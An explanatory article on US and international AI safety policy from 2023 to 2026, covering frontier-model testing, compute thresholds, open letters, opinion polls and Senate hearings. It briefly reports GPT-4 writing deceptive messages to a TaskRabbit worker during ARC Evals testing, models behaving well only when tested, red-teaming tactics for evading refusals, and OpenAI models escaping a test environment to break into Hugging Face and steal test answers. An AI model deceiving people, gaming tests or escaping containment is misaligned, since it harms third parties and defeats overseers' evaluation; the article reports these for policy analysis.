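# Congressional and public attention to AI safety in 2023–2024 and the testing of frontier models

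## What it means to require testing of a frontier AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Training one can cost a company tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and millions of people may use it within days of its release. In 2023 and 2024, many lawmakers, researchers and heads of AI companies argued that somebody should test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. They used "testing" to mean several activities, and the requirements they had in mind ranged from a public promise to a government permit.

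Researchers have defined frontier models in different ways. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early proposal by researchers at AI companies, universities and think tanks, defined them as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes "could" because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise to use in regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counted any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model stops qualifying as better ones appear. Legislators have mostly preferred to define frontier models by the amount of computation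 used in training, which a developer can calculate in advance.

### Evaluations, red teaming, audits and licences

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine such capabilities, including breaking into computer systems, helping to build weapons and spreading copies of itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, ran an early evaluation of this kind, testing whether the model could copy and sustain itself without human help. As part of this work, the testers had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

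A required test needs a pass mark. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025), a guide to test design, recommends that testers agree, while designing the test, on the level at which a capability counts as dangerous, rather than debate it once the results are in.

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a red teamer might pose as a novelist, switch languages, or split the request into many innocent-looking questions. An evaluation usually gives a score that testers can compare across models, while red teaming gives a list of failures whose length depends partly on the red teamers' skill and patience. The two overlap in practice. Shevlane and colleagues report that GPT-4's red teamers also tested whether it could buy certain chemicals.

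In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer checks that the developer has done what a rule or its own policy requires. If a company had promised to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, an auditor would ask for the test records, confirm that the company tested the version it released, and check who signed off on the result. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need deep access to non-public information, because a developer that "checks its own homework" has a commercial reason to find no problems. Shevlane and colleagues use the term "external model audit" more narrowly, for an outsider's own evaluation of the model.

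Under a licensing rule, a developer needs a government permit to train or release certain models, and test results can determine whether the government grants or withdraws it. The usual comparison is with medicines, because a manufacturer can sell a new drug only after proper testing. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. They suggest considering a development licence because thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use new models internally first. They think licensing is justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warn that it could burden developers of 2023 models out of proportion to the danger.

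Specialists agreed early on that companies should test their models. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society in April and May 2023. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that leading laboratories should carry out dangerous-capability evaluations, and the same share supported red teaming and third-party model audits. Support was weaker for notifying a government before deployment, which averaged 0.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.9 for the evaluations. The researchers chose the sample for its expertise in these risks, so the results do not represent wider opinion, and the statements concerned what laboratories should do, not what the law should require.

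A failed test shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a passed test is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have found the right prompt. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step made it much more capable. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also behave well only during the test.

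### Four questions to ask of any testing rule

How much a rule or promise demands depends on whether the developer must test, who does the testing, who sees the results, and what happens after a bad result. The table shows the usual answers for four arrangements, from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | Must the developer test? | Who does the testing? | Who sees the results? | What follows from a bad result? |
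|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to test | No law obliges it to | Whoever the developer chooses | Whoever the developer chooses | Whatever the developer decides |
| Duty to report tests | No, but it must hand over the results of tests it runs | Usually the developer | A government body | Nothing automatic, though officials now know |
| Duty to test | Yes | The developer, or an outsider if the rule says so | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule; a developer may satisfy the duty merely by testing |
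| Test that must be passed before release | Yes | A regulator, or a tester the regulator accepts | The regulator | The developer may not release the model |

A duty to report tests differs from a duty to test. Under a rule that requires only reporting, a company that runs no tests has nothing to report and has broken no law. Even careful writers can confuse the two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the American executive order of October 2023 in one place as requiring companies to share the results of red teaming, and in another as requiring them to conduct it.

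The fourth question is whether the law requires only that a model be tested or also that it pass. A developer might run every evaluation that a statute demands, learn that its model gives real help to someone growing a pathogen, file the result and release the model anyway. Whether that is lawful depends on what else the statute contains. Shevlane and colleagues say a responsible developer would respond to such a result by studying the cause, changing the training methods, training a weaker model, restricting who may use the model, or withholding it. Each of these takes time or money, so it matters whether the developer alone makes the choice.

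Testing requirements also differ in how they are enforced. Anderljung and colleagues describe a progression that starts with voluntary self-regulation, moves to a supervisory authority that can fine or publicly name companies that break mandatory standards, and ends with licensing. A supervisor typically acts after a breach, whereas a licensing authority can block a release before any harm occurs.

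### Compute thresholds and a worked example

Any testing rule has to specify which models it covers. The common device is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For most large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

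C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains that the 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, and working backwards through the model to see how each parameter should change takes about four more. The study also checked the formula against a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

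Now take an invented model with 10^12 parameters (one trillion), trained on 3.3 × 10^13 tokens (33 trillion). The sum is

6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13 = 1.98 × 10^26,

or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That puts the model above both the 10^26 line in the American order of October 2023 and the 10^25 line in the European Union's AI Act.

A developer can check the figure using the hardware and training time. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. With 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second and running at half that rate, the invented model would take about 93 days to train. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 per cent margin of error, so an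 estimate for this model could range from about 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds throughout.

This example assumes that training cost $150 million and that the developer has yearly revenue of $1 billion. The training cost is plausible because Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, which implies roughly $140 million for this model. Their estimate counts only chip rental for the main training run, at an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour. At the same price, the 93-day run above would cost about $200 million. Revenue matters because some laws apply in full only to larger developers or base fines on revenue. The developer will have spent the $150 million before the finished model's pre-deployment tests begin, so it has a strong reason to hope for a good result.

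A model's design can affect whether it crosses a compute threshold. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters work on each token, and Erben and colleagues advise counting only those when estimating training compute. If a tenth of the hypothetical model's parameters were active for each token, its training compute would fall to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the American threshold, though the developer could still advertise a trillion parameters.

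### Why compute is only a rough sign of danger

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because it is linked to risk through three imperfect correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's error in predicting text, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. How much risk a capability creates also depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. For example, a model that can design a dangerous pathogen is less of a threat if the companies that make DNA to order screen the orders they receive.

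The earlier steps have weakened as well. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year. According to estimates cited by Heim and Koessler, further work after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in compute would, and it usually adds little to the total compute used. Newer systems also "reason" at length before answering. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that for such systems, inference, the computing done each time someone uses the model, may matter as much as training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, found that no existing threshold regime attached any obligation to it.

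Osogami considers the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP arbitrary and without scientific grounding. This is a fair objection, mainly to using the number to decide whether a model is safe. Unlike better measures, compute can be calculated before training begins, when there is no model to test. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also check it without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter to choose which models to test, then using the test results to decide which safeguards to require. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns against using compute alone to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The invented model's 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a good reason to run the biological-weapons test, but the developer can predict almost nothing about the result from that figure.

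### What gives a testing rule legal force

Most of the American activity in 2023 and 2024 took the form of hearings, frameworks and bills, none of which bind companies. At a hearing, members of a congressional committee question witnesses, but the hearing creates no duty to test, even if witnesses strongly call for one. A framework is an outline of what senators think a future law should contain or what an agency considers good practice, and companies are free to ignore it. A bill is a proposed law. It has no force until enacted, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it before that Congress's two-year term ends.

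A bill normally becomes a federal statute when both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the President signs it. If the President vetoes it, a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override the veto. Courts and agencies can then enforce the statute until a later statute repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it expires under its own terms. State legislatures also make statutes, subject to the governor's veto.

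An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies. It can impose requirements on private companies only under powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the President. A later President can revoke it without Congress, as President Trump did with the October 2023 order. Even if the developer of the invented model had made a public promise, testified at a hearing and endorsed a framework, it would still have no legal duty to run any tests.

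### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2024

- **November 2022:** release of ChatGPT
- **March 2023:** release of GPT-4; open letter calling for a six-month pause in training
- **May 2023:** Senate subcommittee hearing on rules for AI (16 May); one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction
- **July 2023:** voluntary commitments at the White House
- **September 2023:** Blumenthal–Hawley framework; first Senate AI Insight Forum
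- **October 2023:** Executive Order 14110
- **November 2023:** Bletchley summit
- **December 2023:** political agreement on the EU AI Act
- **May 2024:** Senate working group's AI roadmap; Seoul summit
- **August 2024:** entry into force of the EU AI Act
- **September 2024:** veto of California's Senate Bill 1047
- **November 2024:** US presidential election
- **December 2024:** report of the House task force on AI

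## How public concern about AI grew, and what the polls measured

### The open letters of 2023

ChatGPT reached millions of people within weeks of its release in November 2022. The first widely reported demand to slow the technology down was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. By August 2026 the total had reached 31,810.

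The number of signatures on the Future of Life Institute's open letter is a loose measure of agreement with it. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signers first learned of it when they were invited to sign. Someone shared the letter on social media before the planned date, and malicious users added false names. The institute also acknowledged that some genuine signers disagreed with parts of the letter.

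The signers made fairly general requests about testing and named no particular test. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also wanted governments to create a regulator for AI, track large pools of computing power and build a system of auditing and certification. They clearly answered only the second of the four questions in the previous section, by asking for outside audits. They did not specify who would see the results or what a regulator could do about a bad one.

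The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", so the developer of the hypothetical model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could not have been sure whether the pause applied to that model. The institute later suggested that a pause could cover training runs above a compute threshold, but gave no number. No major laboratory adopted the pause.

In early May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. Critics often accused company executives who gave similar warnings of promoting a product, but they could less easily accuse Hinton of this after he left.

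Hinton signed a much shorter text at the end of that month. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single sentence, which held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement did not call for testing or any other policy, so a person could sign it while opposing every testing law then under consideration. The organisers kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and a brief statement might open up discussion, according to the preamble cited in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing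 ploy, since a company that warns of its product's terrible power also advertises that power.

In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI, published *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a letter calling for three US policies to address present harms and future threats together. It came closer than the pause letter to proposing a testing rule but attracted far less attention.

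### The argument over which risks mattered

Many researchers who had spent years documenting the harms of existing systems objected to the letters. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a dispute between an "AI-Ethics" community focused on immediate effects and an "AI-Safety" community focused on existential threats. It traces their arguments, some of which ended in personal confrontations, through Twitter, academic conferences, preprints and public wagers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recounts that Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, questioned at a conference in June 2023 how much serious attention the existential worries deserved. Other people thought both camps exaggerated. By November 2023 the technology press was explaining "effective accelerationism", a movement whose supporters wanted AI to advance as fast as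 possible and mocked their opponents as "doomers" and "decels".

The split affected what people meant by testing. An evaluation that checks whether a model can help make a pathogen does not test whether an employer's software rejects older applicants. Someone worried about such discrimination could see the new interest in frontier models as a way to shift regulators' attention from products already in use to hypothetical dangers. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive, and pointed to its support for European and American rules on current harms.

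Experiments can partly test whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which participants who read existential-risk narratives became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. Legislators' and funders' attention could still shift even if individuals care about both, because a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days and a grant for one kind of research may leave less money for another.

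The two-camp picture is a simplification, as the title of *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) says, but it fits this debate, which is unusually divided. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classified 209 conclusions about existential risk and found 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral. On employment, optimistic conclusions outnumbered pessimistic ones by 66 to 36. These are counts of arguments in one collection, and people with firm views are more likely to argue in public, so the wider population was probably less divided.

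### How much coverage there was, and of what

Several teams have measured the growth in attention directly. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although their abstract gives the increase as tenfold. They left out subscription newspapers such as the *New York Times*, so the sample reflects what a casual reader would find for free.

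They then used software to label the kind of situation each sentence described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Multiplying these shares by the monthly averages gives roughly 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT and 377 after it, so most of the increase came from growth in coverage overall.

The change in tone appeared larger when two annotators each read 400 sentences containing danger-related language, half from before the release and half from after. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent in one annotator's count and from 31 to 67.5 per cent in the other's. Much of this concerned fraud, cheating and other specific misuses. The share describing broad or unspecified threats, the category closest to the language of the open letters, roughly doubled in both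 counts, to around 30 per cent.

Existential risk nevertheless took up a small part of the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out 16,312 that reported negative impacts of AI and sorted the impacts into categories. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6 per cent of these articles, legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations in 32.9 per cent, and existential risks in 7.24 per cent. Existential risks therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, or under 3 per cent of the whole collection.

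The percentages are approximate, because about 15 per cent of the model's choices were plainly wrong when the researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of 1,060 impacts. Their categories also split up the dangers that frontier testing is supposed to detect. An article about a chatbot explaining how to build a biological weapon, for example, would fall under "content safety" (8.29 per cent), not existential risk. Even so, errors of this size could not make existential risk the main subject of the coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a smaller study of Swedish news, similarly found that articles about short-term risks increased much more after ChatGPT than articles about long-term ones, and that most articles in the sample made no central argument about risk.

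Social media posts are harder to interpret. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) found a surge of AI discussion on Reddit in April 2023 and linked it to the release of GPT-4, but the pause letter had appeared only days earlier and could have contributed. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that users mostly viewed generative AI positively, and that the words most typical of AI tweets after ChatGPT's release included "memecoins" and "binance", the name of a cryptocurrency exchange. This suggests that much of the apparent public conversation about AI was cryptocurrency promotion. In *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024), a study of Twitter discussion around the pause letter, standard sentiment software missed a change in the debate that the researchers could see for themselves, so they had to track keywords instead.

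### What pollsters asked

Polls reach people who never post about AI, so they are a better guide to general opinion. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Concern rose sharply in 2023 and had not fallen back by 2025. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and similar surveys. It notes that concern has consistently outweighed excitement, and that a substantial share of people choose the middle answer when pollsters offer one.

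Being concerned about AI does not necessarily mean wanting a law that requires testing. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, commissioned YouGov polls in 2023 in which far more American voters wanted to slow AI development than to speed it up. Gallup later asked directly about testing, and more respondents wanted independent experts to run safety tests than wanted the government or the companies to do so. This result is unusually close to the second of the four questions, but it does not show whether respondents thought the tests should be compulsory or what they thought should happen to a model that fails.

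Hatz and colleagues asked elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release, surveying 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose 18 percentage points, from 56 to 74 per cent. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 points.

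| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| The same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Overall effect of AI until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Overall effect of AI until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16 because Republican support grew faster. ChatGPT may not explain the whole change. The survey had no comparison group that ChatGPT had not reached, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences in the same period. The second wave also went out just as the open letters and Hinton's departure were in the news.

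The officials answered a question about regulation in general. In a separate list of policies, 72 per cent backed regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 52 per cent backed auditing hiring software for bias. No item covered requiring developers to test frontier models before release. County and township officials also have little say over such tests, though they may carry their views into state politics.

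### Why support can look larger than it is

Many of these results come from statements with which people could agree or disagree. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, out of politeness or because they have not thought about the subject. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, and simple arithmetic shows its effect. If a share *a* of the sample agrees with everything, and a share *s* of the remaining people really support a proposal, the poll will show

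agreement = a + (1 − a) × s.

Suppose a fifth of the sample agrees with any proposal and the rest divide evenly over mandatory testing. The poll will show 60 per cent in favour. A proposal to leave testing to the companies would also have received 60 per cent.

A survey by the manufacturer 3M helps show how much agreement bias, the tendency to agree with any statement, could inflate support for regulation. The polling company Morning Consult interviewed 10,000 adults in ten countries in December 2023 and January 2024. Seth (2024) reports in *Public Perception of AI* that 77 per cent agreed that AI needs to be "heavily regulated". In the same set of statements, only 48 per cent agreed that they were worried about AI replacing their job. People who agree with everything would have agreed with both, so they can make up at most 48 per cent of the sample. Even at that implausible maximum, which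 would account for much of the 77 per cent, a majority of the other respondents (about 56 per cent) would have supported heavy regulation.

The country results show signs of the bias. Respondents in China, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea were the most worried about losing their jobs to AI, and were also well above average in agreeing that it is a tool for solving problems. A person can sensibly believe both, but a national habit of agreeing with survey statements would produce the same pattern. The results also depend on whether a pollster counts everyone who agreed or only those who agreed strongly. For the statement about AI as a tool, those figures were 68 per cent and 24 per cent.

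The same check works for the local officials. Only 24 per cent of them agreed that a universal basic income would be a beneficial response to AI, so at most about a quarter can have been agreeing with everything. If that many were, support for regulation among the others rose from about 42 to 66 per cent. The wording might therefore have produced the 2022 majority, but it did not produce the increase, because it stayed the same.

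Pollsters can reduce agreement bias by offering several options instead of a statement to approve, because a respondent who merely wants to be agreeable then has no obvious answer to give. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a survey in which 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts chose whether AI progress should pause, slow down, continue at its present speed or accelerate. They also said whether companies, governments or international bodies should be responsible for managing the risks.

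Wording can also mislead by leaving things out. "Heavily regulated" might mean a licence for frontier models to one person and a ban on fake celebrity videos to another. Most of the questions omit the possible drawbacks of regulation, such as a delayed medical application or an advantage for a foreign competitor. People who support regulation may change their minds when they learn about these drawbacks.

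Whoever pays for a poll usually chooses the questions and decides which answers to publicise. When the Center for AI Safety announced its extinction statement, it cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, but did not give the question or the sample. The AI Policy Institute has an obvious interest in showing that voters want regulation, and 3M has one in learning how the public views companies that use AI. These interests are a reason to read the questionnaires, but not to dismiss the results. 3M had little to gain from finding that 77 per cent want heavy regulation, so that finding is somewhat more believable. In 2024 supporters and opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 published rival polls on it, with differently worded questions and opposite results.

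### Support and salience

A politician deciding whether to spend time on a testing bill needs to know how many voters support it and how salient it is, meaning how many will remember it when they vote. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name important issues without offering a list. When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and 2024 to name the most important problem facing the country, they mainly named government, immigration and the economy, and rarely mentioned AI. Yet large majorities in the same period supported AI regulation whenever a pollster asked about it.

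The local officials showed a similar gap. In 2023, 74 per cent of them thought the government should regulate AI. But across the two waves, only 30 per cent thought they were likely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, while 57 per cent thought it unlikely, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. These figures measure officials' expectations about their own work, so they are an imperfect substitute for salience. Still, they suggest that many officials supported regulation as a task for others.

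When most people support a policy but few treat it as a priority, legislators have public backing to act but little reason to hurry. Organised interests also gain influence, because a company that would have to pay for the tests will follow a bill closely, while most people who favour testing have never heard of the bill. News coverage probably did little to draw attention to testing. Readers saw far more about AI than before, but mostly about jobs, deception and privacy, and even someone who read all of it might never have come across a dangerous-capability evaluation.

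### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2025 the institute behind the pause letter had made a more drastic demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement had 134,015 signatures by August 2026, over four times as many as the pause letter, but anyone could sign either one, and both totals depend on how well the organisers publicised them.

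On 28 July 2026, workers at the companies made a more cautious request in the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development across the industry, if that became necessary. They were mainly concerned that AI systems might soon carry out AI research themselves, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. A list saved that day by a GitHub user had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the statement.

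A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement as coming in the wake of that breach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement in 2023 but not the pause letter. He now said that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

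| Letter | Main request | Request on testing | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Outside audits of shared safety protocols, and a certification system | 31,810 by August 2026, open to anyone |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | None | Hundreds of researchers and executives at its launch |
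| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for tools that could slow development | None | More than 1,300 AI company employees by early August 2026 |

The 2026 signers had more direct knowledge of frontier models than most signers of the pause letter, and more to lose from a slowdown, but they were a small minority of their colleagues. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relayed an estimate that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, worried about their jobs or missed the email.

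They also asked for less than the signers of 2023. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. The modest wording helped attract senior signers but also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, accused the drafters of playing down the danger. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* objected that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies, and warned against taking any decision to slow AI lightly, given the benefits at stake.

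The statement briefly mentions existing work on monitoring model releases but would not require anyone to test anything. One signer from Google DeepMind wrote that testing might not be enough by itself, because researchers can test whether a system behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. On 4 August, the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) announced his support for the letter and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", a demand the letter's signers had not made.

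## The Senate hearings and the testing regime their witnesses described

Less than two months after the pause letter, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law began asking what a law on advanced AI should contain. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. It held six hearings titled "Oversight of A.I." between May 2023 and September 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, counted 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony.

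The hearings of 16 May and 25 July 2023 dealt with the rules Congress might write. The official transcripts are in two Senate Judiciary Committee volumes, one for each hearing, that share the main title *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Later hearings covered legislation, journalism and election deepfakes. People who had worked inside AI companies testified at the last one, on 17 September 2024.

### A licence for the most capable models

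Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the May hearing that his company had spent more than six months on evaluations, outside red teaming and dangerous-capability tests before it released GPT-4. He suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

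Altman gave more detail when John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards built on dangerous-capability evaluations, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards. Together these proposals would make passing a test a condition of release, which is the strongest of the four arrangements described earlier.

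These ideas were already common among specialists. ARC Evals had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and a survey by Schuett and colleagues in the weeks before the hearing had found almost unanimous support for such evaluations and for outside audits. Altman's testimony added a call for legal requirements. The survey had asked only what laboratories should do, and it had found weaker support even for notifying a government before deployment, a much milder step than licensing.

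Altman's proposal also had a limit that he did not mention in his answer to Kennedy. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what a licensing scheme would look like, he said it was meant for later systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do at the time. AGI means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. On that reading, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence.

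The timing of the tests was also unclear. Hawley asked whether the witnesses supported the pause letter's six-month moratorium. Altman replied that audits, red teaming and safety standards that a model must pass "before training" mattered more than a pause of fixed length. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, but a check at that stage could cover the developer's security, its plans or the abilities of its previous model. Altman did not say which he meant.

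Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how a law should define the systems it covered. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though officials would have to move it up or down over time. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Asked for examples, he suggested models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and models that could help create new biological agents.

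The choice of threshold would determine when the developer of the invented model learned whether it needed a licence. Under a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the developer would know before training began that it needed one, because it planned to use 2 × 10^26. Under a capability threshold, it would have to spend $150 million on training and then test the model to find out. A law based on capability therefore needs a separate rule for who must run that first test. Compute could serve as that rule, much as Heim and Koessler later proposed using it as a first filter.

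### Safety review before wide release

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry, proposed a review modelled on drug approval. Independent scientists would examine a system before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. The developer would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, for qualified outsiders to judge. An agency would then monitor the product in use and could order its recall.

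Marcus was most concerned about scale. He told Kennedy that if a company plans to introduce a product to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He later suggested that a company could first deploy a system to one million or ten million people and find some of the problems before it reached everyone. Drug trials similarly start with small groups and add patients only if the early results are acceptable.

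A safety case requires more of the developer than passing a list of tests, because a model can pass every test and still have a danger that nobody thought to test for. Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, a program that outside developers built soon after OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to connect to other services. It let the model use the internet and write code with little supervision, and Marcus worried about the security risks. Testing GPT-4 alone would have revealed little about this combination, but a reviewer of a safety case could have asked what people might connect to the model. The comparison with medicines is weaker here, because a drug's ingredients stay the same after approval, while a model can gain new tools every week.

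Blumenthal proposed that independent laboratories publish scorecards for AI models, like the nutrition labels on food. He pointed to an existing federal test of facial-recognition software as a precedent. Altman liked the idea and said companies should publish their own test results too. Marcus also supported it but said outside testers need to know what a model was trained on. If the test questions also appear in the training data, the model may score well by repeating remembered answers. Companies generally keep their training data secret, and Marcus complained that outside scientists did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on.

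### IBM's case for regulating uses

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, an approach she called "precision regulation". The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses. For those uses, companies would have to carry out impact assessments showing how their systems performed in tests for bias and other harms. They would also have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system.

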